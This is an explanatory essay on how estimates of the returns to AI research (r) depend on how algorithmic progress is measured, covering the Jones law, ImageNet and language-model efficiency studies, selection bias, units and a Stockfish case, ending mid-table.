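# How the measure of algorithmic progress changes estimates of the returns to AI research

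## What is r, and why does it depend on how progress is measured?

The returns to AI research, usually written r, are the number of times AI algorithms double in efficiency for each doubling of the cumulative effort spent on improving them. Economists have estimated the same kind of ratio for computer hardware, crop yields, medicine and the whole American economy, mostly to learn how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In AI, the ratio also matters because AI systems have begun to do part of the research that produces their successors. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which better systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds still better systems.

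In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good called the runaway version of this loop an "intelligence explosion". *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, an article from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, uses the researcher Ajeya Cotra's terms for the two possible outcomes. The loop will "foom" if each round of progress leads to a bigger next round, and "fizzle" if it leads to a smaller one. In the simplest models, the dividing line is r = 1.

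Much therefore depends on r, the ratio of progress to effort. Effort is awkward to measure, but researchers, dollars and chips can at least be counted. Algorithmic progress is harder to measure, and any errors in measuring it carry over into r.

### Training compute, algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, and training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes. Two labs can use the same amount of training compute and end up with models of different quality because one has cleaner data, a better network design or a better training procedure. Algorithmic efficiency, A, is meant to measure this difference. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define it as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so A doubles when the compute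 needed halves.

Suppose a lab needs 90 units of compute to train a model that reaches some score on a test. A year later, with better methods, it needs 30 units for the same score, so its algorithmic efficiency has tripled. If the lab has also raised its training compute fourfold, to 360 units, it can now do what would have taken 1,080 units the year before. That figure is the lab's effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. It has grown twelvefold, fourfold from more compute and threefold from better methods.

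Cunningham and colleagues give the real example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of roughly 2.5 per year.

### The Jones law of motion

To connect A with the effort behind it, most of this literature uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

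(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ

The left side is the proportional growth rate of A. On the right, I is research input, the effort that goes into finding better algorithms, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The two exponents matter most here.

λ (lambda) is about effort at a single moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Usually they don't, because people working side by side duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate; economists call this stepping on toes. With λ at 0.5, doubling the staff speeds progress up by only about 41%.

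β (beta) is about what earlier success does to later success. When β is positive, the same team gets a smaller percentage improvement as A rises, because the easy finds are gone. The usual name is fishing out. With β at 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given amount of effort can produce. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a homely example: researchers got a gain from removing duplicated text from the web pages they train on, and nobody can collect that gain a second time.

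The returns to research are r = λ/β. This ratio is high when extra effort helps a lot or when ideas run out slowly.

Estimating λ and β separately takes good data. There is a shortcut, though, if progress has been steady. When A grows at a constant rate, the left side of the equation is constant, so the right side must be constant too. A keeps rising, which drags the right side down through A^(−β), and research input has to rise just fast enough to cancel the drag. Taking logarithms of both sides and differentiating with respect to time gives

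λ g_I = β g_A, and therefore r = λ/β = g_A / g_I

where g_A and g_I are the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research input. The returns to research is then simply the growth rate of output over the growth rate of input. The definition in doublings follows as well. When effort grows at a steady exponential rate, its running total grows at that same rate, so A doubles r times for every doubling of the total.

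The shortcut is attractive because it needs only two numbers, and the data often can't support much more. When A and I both grow smoothly, a statistician can estimate the ratio of λ to β but can't tell whether both are large or both are small. Erdil and colleagues show how severe this problem can be, using 67 yearly observations of American productivity and researcher numbers. The two series track each other so closely that the 67 observations are only about as informative as three for separating λ from β.

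Estimating r by dividing growth rates assumes steady growth. For Stockfish, an open-source chess program with unusually detailed records, Erdil and colleagues found that this method gave an estimate almost three times as high as fitting the whole equation to the data. They consider the ratio of growth rates suitable for back-of-the-envelope work. Nobody has records like Stockfish's for AI models, so most of the available estimates for them are of this rough kind.

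### Why the threshold is 1

Now let AI take over all of the research while the stock of computer chips stays fixed. Research input is then the number of AI researchers that the chips can run, and that number rises in proportion to efficiency. Write it as I = cA, where c is the fixed stock of compute, and put it into the Jones equation:

(1/A) dA/dt = θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, which is the same as r above 1, the growth rate of A rises as A grows. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. If they are equal, growth is exponential.

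If λ = 1 and β = 0.5, then r = 2, and each doubling of A takes about 71% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes eight and a half months, the third takes six, and infinitely many doublings take less than three and a half years in total. If instead λ = 0.5 and β = 1, then r = 0.5, and each doubling takes 41% longer than the last, so progress keeps slowing but never stops.

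(The letter r is not standard. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β, the power of A in the equation for dA/dt. That exponent passes 1 exactly when λ/β does, so the threshold agrees even though the values differ.)

Nobody should take the infinity literally, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field does. The useful result is that, under several assumptions, growth is faster than exponential when r is above 1.

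One assumption is that AI does all the research. For the case where people and machines work together, Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by two further quantities: how much capability rises with A, and how much research effort rises with capability. The product is the strength of the loop, and progress accelerates without outside help when it is above 1. Under full automation with I = cA, the two extra quantities multiply to 1, so the product is just r. While people still do much of the work, they probably multiply to less than 1, and r then has to be higher than 1 for progress to accelerate on its own. Tadepalli, who also drops full automation, finds that efficiency must improve fast enough and that the share of research tasks AI can perform must also grow fast enough.

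The simple model also assumes that thinking is the only input, but AI research requires experiments, which need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and the rest to final training runs. If better algorithms don't greatly reduce the compute that experiments need, then doubling A does not double research input, and the model overstates the case for a runaway loop, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

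The efficiency in I = cA also has to be the efficiency of running a finished model, because that determines how many AI researchers a given amount of compute can run. Most of the data measure the efficiency of training a model instead. The two are related, since a lab can do some extra training to get a model that takes less compute to run, but they are not the same. Epoch AI therefore warns that r = 1 is not an exact threshold for estimates based on training efficiency.

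The last assumption, that λ and β stay constant, is easy to miss because it is built into the equation. Ord argues that if they can change, a measurement over a limited stretch of history can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. A value of r above 1 is only limited evidence for one. Ord also points out that each trip round the loop takes time. If designing and training a new model takes some minimum time, A can grow faster than any exponential without going to infinity at a finite date.

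### What the output measure does to r

Suppose all of those assumptions hold. There is still the matter of putting a number on g_A.

Cunningham and colleagues take research input to be tripling every year, based on the growth of lab staff and of the world's stock of AI chips. For the same people, chips and models, r then depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency is measured to be growing. If it also triples every year, r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, the threshold above which progress in the automated loop speeds up and below which it slows down. If it rises tenfold, r = ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, and progress speeds up. If it rises 2.5-fold, r is about 0.83 and progress slows down.

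The calculation uses logarithms because growth compounds. A tenfold rise is about 3.3 doublings and a tripling is about 1.6, so their ratio is about 2.1. Dividing the yearly percentage increases instead (900% by 200%) would give 4.5, which has no meaning in the Jones equation.

Actual estimates vary this widely. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that include a threefold yearly gain for pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and a tenfold yearly gain for everything that goes into building a model. They use the threefold gain in their own calibration. If they had used the tenfold gain with the same figure for research input, r would have been about twice as large.

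Tadepalli estimates how much this matters compared with the other unknowns. The paper's model has six uncertain inputs. Tadepalli drew all six at random 200,000 times, checked whether an explosion occurred in each draw, and calculated how much of the uncertainty about whether one occurs would go away if a single input were known exactly. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of that uncertainty. Knowing the growth of research input would remove 11%, and no other single input more than 2%. The sources also disagree most about the rate of efficiency progress. The four estimates that Tadepalli pools run from about 1.1 times a year to 3.2 times a year. The logarithm of this rate is what goes into r, and it is about thirteen times larger for the highest estimate than for the lowest.

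Careful researchers can disagree by that much about past algorithmic progress mainly because they can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly. The closest parallel is total factor productivity in economics. Economists can't observe a country's level of technology, so they measure how much output grew, subtract the part that more workers and machines would account for, and call the remainder productivity growth. The remainder depends on the figures used in the calculation. Erdil and colleagues report that one well-known study put Chinese productivity growth at 3.6% a year from 1978 to 2004, while a standard international dataset, which starts from a different figure for China's output in 1978, puts it near zero.

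Estimates of A come from the same kind of subtraction. Researchers measure how much models improved, subtract the improvement expected from extra training compute alone, and credit the rest to algorithms. A more direct method tracks how the compute needed to reach one fixed score changes over time. Both methods combine many separate improvements, which help some models and tasks more than others, into one number per year. Four choices shape that number.

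The most basic choice is the unit. Tadepalli notes that the level of technology "has no natural units", and Ord gives the example of chess. Chess programs have gained rating points at a roughly steady pace, so their progress is roughly linear in rating. But the rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, and on that measure the programs improved exponentially. Erdil and colleagues suggest using the Jones law to choose the unit, by picking the scale on which exponentially growing effort should eventually produce exponentially growing output. This is sensible, but it means deciding how progress should look before anyone has measured it.

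The measured gain also depends on the size of the model. Some new methods save a little compute in a small training run and a great deal in a large one. Cunningham and colleagues cite work that found pretraining efficiency rising 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of the largest models, so a single value of A cannot represent both.

The choice of benchmark matters for a similar reason. Compute savings on one test may not carry over to another, so the compute needed to pass a narrow test can fall sharply while a broad test needs almost as much as before. Progress also varies by problem in other kinds of software. Erdil and colleagues use a doubling time of two years for programs that solve a standard kind of logic puzzle, but note that progress was much faster on some puzzles and much slower on others.

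Finally, researchers choose which models, tests and discoveries to include in the data. Labs keep many of their methods private, and outsiders' estimates of training compute have been unreliable for models released since 2024. Tadepalli gives the most weight to an estimate based on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. That estimate uses a small set of models with freely downloadable weights, over about a year and a half.

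## How is algorithmic progress turned into a number?

Researchers can track the compute needed to reach a fixed score (the fixed-threshold method) or estimate the improvement that extra compute doesn't explain (the scaling-law method). For image recognition, the required compute halved every 16 months by the fixed-threshold method and every 9 months by the scaling-law method. Replacing the 9-month figure with the 16-month one cuts a prominent estimate of r, the returns to AI research, from about 3 to about 1.7.

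### Picking a score and tracking the compute

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI used AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012, as their baseline. They trained a copy of it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the correct label was among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images. They then trained newer networks, mostly from public code, until each one reached that score.

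A network's training compute is the arithmetic per image, times the number of images in one pass through the data, times the number of passes. The estimate uses the network with the least training compute at each date. GoogLeNet, an early successor to AlexNet, needed an eleventh as many passes, but each pass took about 2.6 times as much arithmetic, so the total fell 4.3-fold. By 2019, EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half the arithmetic in each, so the total fell 44-fold. Training compute therefore halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency per year.

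This result follows almost directly from the definition of algorithmic efficiency and needs no theory of how performance grows with compute, but it still depends on small choices. Many of the newer networks jumped past the threshold 31 passes in, when the training code cut the size of each adjustment tenfold. Hernandez and Brown smoothed out those cuts, which often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold and made no meaningful difference to final accuracy. They also note that AlexNet had reached 78.8% after only 62 of its 90 passes. If its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold, and the halving time nearly 18 months.

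When they repeated the exercise with the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger network, they got a halving time of 17 months, almost the same as before. They had worried that the answer would depend heavily on the score they picked. Changing the task made a much bigger difference. In machine translation, the compute needed to match one older system fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months.

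A fixed threshold also misses progress made before somebody first reaches it. Nobody knows how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to match AlexNet, because the experiment would have been too expensive to run. Hernandez and Brown think this missed progress may amount to a factor of 100 or more, so they consider their 44-fold estimate probably too low.

The method is less reliable for recent commercial models because outsiders often don't know the training compute and few models get the same score. Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives an extreme example in a newsletter. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly gain continued for a year, the total would be 5 to the 12th power, or roughly 240 million-fold.

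### Fitting an equation to compute and time

Hernandez and Brown suggested fitting a scaling law, an equation that predicts performance from compute, and using it to estimate how much compute the unaffordable training runs would have needed.

Suppose that doubling the compute lowers the error by 2% among models from the same year, and that each later year lowers it by 3% among models with the same compute. A year of better algorithms then lowers the error as much as 1.5 doublings of compute, so the compute needed to reach a given error halves every eight months.

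Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, did this with a collection of 124 image-recognition models tested on ImageNet. Their equation, leaving out random error, is

accuracy = S(C) × S(D)

C = c + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = d + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(data)

Here S is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Accuracy is a product, so a model needs enough of both compute and data to do well. In the equation for C, one more year has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8. Erdil and Besiroglu then refitted the equation to many random resamplings of their data and got an average halving time of 8.95 months, or a 2.5-fold gain a year. Their 95% interval runs from 3.55 to 25.4 months, or from a tenfold gain a year to a 1.4-fold one.

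They give two reasons why their halving time is shorter than 16 months. One is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy threshold by later standards, and easy thresholds make progress look slow because older methods can reach them with a bit more compute. In their data, the halving time falls from 7.7 months at 60% accuracy to 0.67 months at 88%, counting only a network's first guess. But this doesn't explain the gap. AlexNet scores around 63% on this measure, and at a comparable threshold their data give a halving time of less than eight months, while Hernandez and Brown got 16. The two groups must differ in something else, such as which models they included or how they counted compute.

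Their other reason is that better software libraries for graphics chips may have helped the re-trained copy of AlexNet. This is less convincing because both studies count arithmetic operations, and a faster library does the same operations in less time.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, carried the method over to text. They measured performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. (Many papers report perplexity, the exponential of the loss. Lower is better for both.) They began with a known scaling law and let the model and its data become more effective every year:

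L = E + a / (N e^(uT))^p + b / (D e^(vT))^q

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the model, D is the amount of training text, and T is the number of years since some starting date. E is a floor that no model's loss can go below, and the exponents p and q set how quickly the loss falls as models and data grow. The letters differ from the paper's to avoid confusion with those in the Jones equation.

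The rates u and v represent algorithmic progress. If v is 0.5, a given amount of text is as effective after one year as e^0.5, or 1.65, times as much text was at the start. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so algorithmic efficiency grows at a rate of u + v, and the halving time is ln 2 / (u + v).

To estimate those rates, Ho and colleagues collected over 400 models from about 200 papers and their own tests, with scores on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. Of these models, 231 had enough information to use, and the main analysis includes at most three from any one paper. They compared around 90 variants of the equation by how well each predicted results for models left out of the fitting. They estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold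 reduction each year.

The estimate of the total, u + v, seems to be more stable than the separate estimates of u and v. Ho has since written that most of the gain appeared to come from better use of data, but that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes attributed it to better use of parameters instead. Either gain is also hard to separate from growth in compute, because newer models usually have both better algorithms and more compute. Ho and colleagues also tried dropping every model built on the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. The interval for the halving time then ran from below zero to several months, so it was impossible to tell from the remaining models whether algorithms had improved at all.

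Projecting the trend over the nine years from 2014 gives a gain of around 22,000-fold. Nobody has directly observed a gain that large, and the largest in the data set is below 10,000-fold. Ho and colleagues are cautious about the projection, partly because some improvements help large models much more than small ones.

### Why the range around eight months grew

People quote the eight-month figure with two different ranges. The preprint of March 2024 has 5 to 14 months, and Epoch AI still gives that range on its summary page. In the version that appeared at the NeurIPS conference later that year, Ho and colleagues give about 2 to 22 months. The two versions contain four separate estimates:

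| Version | What the estimate covers | Halving time (months) | Interval (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | The preferred equation | 8.4 | 4.5 to 14.3 |
| Preprint | The ten best equations, pooled | 7.8 | 1.5 to 17.6 |
| Conference | The preferred equation | 6.1 | 3.3 to 11.3 |
| Conference | A wider pool of equations | 7.5 | 1.7 to 22.5 |

The headline range is wider in the conference version, where it comes from the pool and so includes uncertainty about which equation is right, than in the preprint, where it comes from the preferred equation and covers only the uncertainty that remains once that equation is chosen. The range for the preferred equation itself did not widen. The conference version's abstract calls the new headline range a 90% interval, but the body of the paper calls it a 95% one. Ho gives updated data as a further reason for the change, and adds that Parker Whitfill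 found a bug in the code that hardly affected the numbers.

The wider range reflects the uncertainty better, since several of the equations fit the data about equally well, but it makes the study much less useful for judging r. If research input triples every year, as in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, a halving time of eight months gives an r of 0.95. The old range of halving times gives values of r from 0.54 to 1.5, while the wider one gives 0.34 to 3.8.

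### What 16 months does to r

For the same research input, r is inversely proportional to the halving time, so lengthening the halving time from 9 months to 16 multiplies r by 9/16.

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden make this adjustment in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. They start from an r of 1.4 for image recognition, from Erdil and colleagues, which they consider the best data available. They double it to 2.8 because better training methods make models more capable as well as cheaper. They raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompting. Then they lower it to 3 because the compute for experiments would stop growing in a software-only explosion.

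The figure of 3 therefore combines one measured value with three judgements, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge. They describe the doubling as an estimate between 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity.

The next step lowers the estimate from 3 to about 1.7. Researchers kept getting more hardware, and some of their discoveries may have been easy ones that only became available at each new scale. If hardware stops growing, such discoveries stop too. Davidson and Houlden reason that a fixed-threshold estimate leaves out this effect because it tracks a single level of performance, so they replace the 9-month figure with the 16-month one. Finally, they make a deduction for ideas becoming harder to find as software nears its limits, which brings their central estimate to 1.2.

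Making the same swap in the original estimate would lower r from 1.4 to about 0.8. At that point in the chain, r is above or below 1 depending on which of two published measurements of progress on the same benchmark is used.

Growing hardware probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 9 and 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu's interval extends to 25.4 months, so 16 is well inside it and the two figures may not disagree. None of their explanations for the gap involves improvements that are easy to find at new scales. The 16-month figure also comes from holding the score fixed, not the hardware. Matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, so the training runs behind the figure were shrinking. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge this in a footnote and suspect that progress at a constant hardware scale would be slightly faster. Hernandez and Brown believe 44-fold is too low,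 which also suggests a higher r. The factor of 9/16 therefore looks like a rough allowance for hardware growth.

### Are all labs equally good?

In the equation for language models, algorithms improve only with time, so two models from the same date with the same number of parameters and amount of training data get the same predicted loss on a given test. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that this can't be literally true, since it would mean that Anthropic, xAI and a university group all had equally good algorithms in 2025.

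Differences between labs would do no harm if they were random. The trouble is that labs choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their methods are. Whitfill simplifies the equation to show the effect, ignoring the limit on model size and the floor E:

ln L = constant − q ln D − mT − qε

The new term ε is a lab's hidden advantage over others at the same date, and m is the effect of one more year. The rate of progress, v, is m/q. Fitting this equation without ε gives the wrong q if ε and D are related.

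If the labs with the best algorithms also use the most data, the fit credits data with some of the gains from better algorithms, so q comes out too high and progress looks slower than it was. Whitfill also describes the opposite case, in which a lab with much better algorithms may beat its rivals with a modest amount of data and have no reason to buy more. Then q comes out too low and progress looks faster than it was. Nobody knows which case is more common.

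To see how large the error could be, Whitfill simulated data using the real dates and data-set sizes from the language-model study and a true progress rate of 45% a year. The standard fit gave 16.5% a year when the correlation between hidden quality and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. Whitfill warns against taking the exact size of these errors seriously, because it depends on how much the simulation assumes labs differ.

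The claim that progress may be nine times slower comes from a separate comparison of two estimates of q. Experiments that held the algorithm fixed and varied only the scale gave a q of around 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. Because the rate of progress is m/q, replacing 0.04 with 0.37 divides the rate by roughly nine. A halving time of eight months would become six years, and algorithmic efficiency would grow by only 12% a year. With research input tripling annually, r would be about 0.1.

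Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and there is reason to doubt it. Dividing by nine corrects only q, but the formulas in the note's appendix show that hidden quality also distorts m. If hidden differences between labs explained the whole gap between 0.04 and 0.37, those formulas would put the true rate at about a ninth of the measured rate, minus about nine-tenths of the yearly growth in the logarithm of data-set size. With a measured halving time of eight months, the true rate would be negative if training sets grew by more than about 13% a year. They grew far faster, and language-model algorithms surely did not get worse between 2012 and 2023, so differences between labs can account for only part of the gap.

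The floor E probably accounts for some of the rest. The scaling law behind the experiments includes it, but Ho and colleagues mostly left it out because they couldn't estimate it reliably from their data. Extra data can only reduce the part of the loss above the floor, so an exponent fitted to the whole loss comes out smaller than one fitted to that part alone. They report that leaving the floor out made no practical difference to the halving times, as expected if m and q shrink together. In that case, a small q is not evidence that progress is overstated.

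Ho replied to Whitfill in the Epoch AI newsletter, calling the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and accepting that growth could be up to nine times slower than the paper estimates. But Ho still thinks the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, mainly because different approaches all give fast rates. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of those approaches use observed models rather than experiments, and Whitfill's argument applies to nearly all such work.

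One of Ho's examples holds up better. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores substantially higher than its GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with the same amount of training compute. From this, Ho calculates a two- to fivefold gain per year. Both models come from the same lab, so differences between labs can't distort the comparison, but it depends on a single exam.

The language-model study also uses data only up to 2023 and covers only pretraining. Newer estimates, which mostly use recent models and scores combined from many benchmarks, tend to be higher. Ho lists central estimates of 3-fold to 16-fold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, estimates 16- to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025. Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold.

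Observing more models won't settle Whitfill's objection, because labs will still choose their own compute. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue for controlled tests. Researchers could train models with different combinations of old and new algorithms and data, or give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and see how much each team discovers. Ho and Whitfill concede that few organisations could run such tests at full size, since checking whether an improvement works at the scale of the largest models takes as much compute as training one.

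## Can a change of unit alone push r above or below 1?

A change of unit alone can move r from one side of 1 to the other, because r counts doublings and the same progress makes more doublings in some units than in others. When algorithmic efficiency A doubles once, A² doubles twice, so a researcher who records A² gets an r twice as large. The threshold moves by the same factor, so changing the unit makes the forecast wrong only if somebody compares the new r with the old threshold.

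The Jones law holds equally well in both units. Let B = A^k, where k is any positive number. Then

(1/B) dB/dt = k (1/A) dA/dt = kθ A^(−β) I^λ

Since A = B^(1/k), the right side can also use B:

(1/B) dB/dt = kθ B^(−β/k) I^λ

This is the Jones law again, with kθ in place of θ and β/k in place of β. The exponent λ stays the same, so the returns to research are now λ/(β/k), or k times r. More data can't show which version is right, because the law fits any record exactly as well with B as with A.

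Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing a unit in which output eventually grows exponentially when effort does. This rule can decide between a quantity and its logarithm, because if the quantity grows exponentially, its logarithm grows only linearly. But it can't decide between A, A² and the square root of A, because if one of them grows exponentially, so do the others. The rule therefore allows exactly those changes of unit that multiply r.

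### The unit in which the threshold is 1

Suppose again that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that I = cA and progress accelerates when λ is larger than β. In the new unit, I = cB^(1/k), and the law becomes

(1/B) dB/dt = kθ c^λ B^((λ−β)/k)

The growth rate still rises with B only when λ is larger than β. But r in the new unit is kλ/β, so the threshold is now k. If r is 0.8 in units of A, progress slows down. In units of A², r is 1.6, but progress still slows down because the threshold is 2.

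The threshold is 1 only when the unit is proportional to the research labour that AI supplies. That is why Epoch AI describes A in this argument as the number of human-equivalent research hours that a given amount of computing produces. If that number doubles, the same chips do twice as much research. Any other unit needs a conversion. If research labour rises as the power φ (phi) of the recorded efficiency, the condition for acceleration is

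r × φ > 1

For research hours, φ is 1. For the square of research hours, it is one half.

Erdil and colleagues give an example from ordinary economics in an appendix, although they don't present it as a matter of units. They model an economy with output Y = AK^α, where K is capital, such as machines, and is also the research input. Better technology (a higher A) raises output, which pays for more capital, which raises output again. In steady growth, K therefore rises by 1/(1−α) percent for every 1% rise in A, so φ is 1/(1−α) and the threshold for r is 1−α. If α is a third, growth becomes explosive when r is above two-thirds. Their estimate of r for the whole American economy is about 0.25, which is below both two-thirds and 1.

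### Loop strength

Loop strength has this conversion built in. The two quantities by which Cunningham and colleagues multiply r, the response of capability to A and the response of research effort to capability, are elasticities, and their product is φ. (An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another.)

To see where the product comes from, suppose A rises by 1%. The amount of new progress, dA/dt, then changes for two reasons. Even with the same effort, it changes by (1−β)%, because each percentage gain applies to a larger A but ideas are also harder to find. Better AI also raises research effort by φ%, which adds λφ% to progress. The growth rate of A goes up only if dA/dt rises by more than the 1% that A did:

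(1 − β) + λφ > 1

Rearranging gives λφ > β, which is the same as rφ > 1.

Changing units doesn't affect this product. If a researcher records B = A^k, r becomes k times as large, but each 1% rise in B raises capability only 1/k times as much, so the two factors cancel. The unit of capability cancels too. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. Capability then has an elasticity of about 6.5 to algorithmic efficiency. With the exponential of one-tenth of the index, that elasticity would be 0.65, and the response of research effort to capability would be ten times as large. Cunningham and colleagues make this point for capability, and the same algebra works for the unit of effort.

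The left side of the inequality above, before rearranging, stays on the same side of 1 when the unit changes, but its distance from 1 depends on the unit. If it is 1.2 in units of A, it is 1.1 in units of A². Ord's exponent, 1 + λ − β, which is this sum with φ equal to 1, behaves the same way.

Loop strength solves the unit problem, but it depends on how much research effort rises with capability, which is even harder to measure than algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no evidence on this response, so their calibration can only work out how large it would have to be. One way to measure it would be to study how much a better AI system speeds up whole research projects. Another would be to multiply the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems by how much a better system is worth compared with more copies of the current one, but labs don't publish that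 share.

### A worked case: chess

The r for the chess program Stockfish depends on one conversion constant. Stockfish's developers measure progress in Elo points, a rating system in which the gap between two players predicts the score of a match between them. Only gaps have meaning. The zero point is arbitrary, so it makes no sense to say that a rating grew by 10%, and Erdil and colleagues had to turn rating gains into something that can double. They used

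efficiency gain = exp(ΔElo / 142.987)

where ΔElo is the rise in rating. A gain of 99 points counts as one doubling, meaning that the new version plays as well as the old one would with twice the computing time.

For research input, they counted the tests completed each day on Fishtest, where Stockfish's developers try out proposed changes by having versions of the program play each other. They then fitted the Jones law to 255 measurements of efficiency. The random variation in the model had to allow for sudden jumps because Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020, when it began to judge positions with a small neural network.

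The best fit had λ at 0.392 and β at 0.476, which gives an r of 0.825 with a standard error of 0.15. A value of 1 is just over one standard error away, so the data can't rule it out. Unlike the American productivity data, they do contain some evidence that effort matters. The p-value was 0.004 for the null hypothesis that the number of tests had no effect on progress. Erdil and colleagues still call the evidence weaker than they would like, partly because developers may run more tests when the program looks easy to improve.

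Efficiency grew at 55% a year and the number of tests at 23%, so dividing the growth rates gives 2.4. This is much higher than the fitted estimate because Stockfish was far from steady growth. Under the fitted values, tests growing at 23% a year could sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year in the long run.

Suppose the constant were 100 instead of 142.987, while the program, the games and the number of tests stayed the same. Every efficiency gain would then be the old one raised to the power 1.43. By the derivation above, r would become 1.43 × 0.825, or about 1.18, with a standard error of 0.21. Any constant below 118 would put r above 1.

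A constant of 100 means that doubling the program's speed gains 69 points instead of 99, which chess players can test. According to Stockfish's *Useful data*, a page where the developers post test results, extra speed gains more points when the program has less time to think. Making the program 1% faster gains about 2.1 points in games with 10 seconds for each player plus 0.1 seconds per move, and 1.43 points in games with 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. The longer games imply a constant of 143, which matches the figure that Erdil and colleagues used. The shorter games imply 210, which would lower r to 0.56 in the same calculation, although the rating gains would then have to come from short games too.

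Those figures apply only to speedups of up to about 5%, and large speedups gain fewer points per doubling. In an older test with 60-second games, eight times as much thinking time gained 218 points, or about 73 per doubling. Adding up two matches with 10-second games gives around 390 points for the same eightfold increase, or 131 per doubling. The 60-second result corresponds to a constant of 105, which would make r about 1.13. The hypothetical constant of 100 is therefore close to a value the developers have measured.

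The value of speed also changed as Stockfish improved. In a tournament of very fast games among versions 7 to 15, all starting from the same set of opening positions, a 20% difference in thinking time was worth 38 Elo points to version 7 and about 25 to version 15, so each point came to represent more computing time. Converting Elo to computing time with a fixed constant therefore understates recent progress relative to early progress, and makes ideas seem to run out faster than they did. If the same happened in longer games, the real r for Stockfish is probably higher than 0.825.

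Part of the explanation is that strong programs draw most of their games. The Stockfish team's FAQ gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, a convincing victory that works out to a rating gap of only about 60 points. To get fewer draws, testers start games from positions where one side already has an advantage, and the choice of positions affects the rating. Version 17 was 164 points better than version 14 in 60-second games with one set of openings and 72 points better with another. The first gap counts as a 3.1-fold gain in efficiency and the second as a 1.6-fold gain, using the constant of 142.987.

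Testers can avoid Elo by giving the older program more time until the match is even. Stockfish developers did this for versions 14 and 17. Version 14 needed about 6 times as long in 10-second games and about 16 times as long in 60-second games. The release notes for Stockfish 17 use the lower figure, describing analysis as at least 6 times faster at roughly the same quality. The figure of 16 seems to be an extrapolation, since the published tests stop at 8 times as long, where version 17 was still ahead.

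Matching by time gives a natural unit for the threshold argument, because a program that needs half the computing time can run twice as many copies on the same chips. But the measured gain still depends on the length of the game. From version 14 to version 17, Stockfish gained 2.6 doublings in short games and 4 in long ones. If all of Stockfish's history followed that pattern, r from long games would be about one and a half times r from short games. For AI researchers, the relevant gain would be the one at the length of time they spend thinking.

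### Four other kinds of software

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for four areas where they had only one average rate of progress over several years. They measured input by counting the authors of papers on each subject in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. Besides computer vision, the areas are:

- reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error;
- SAT solvers, which check whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all hold at once;
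- linear programming, which finds the best option, such as the cheapest delivery plan, under a set of fixed limits.

| Area | What a more efficient method saves | Doubling time | Median r | 90% interval | Growth rates divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
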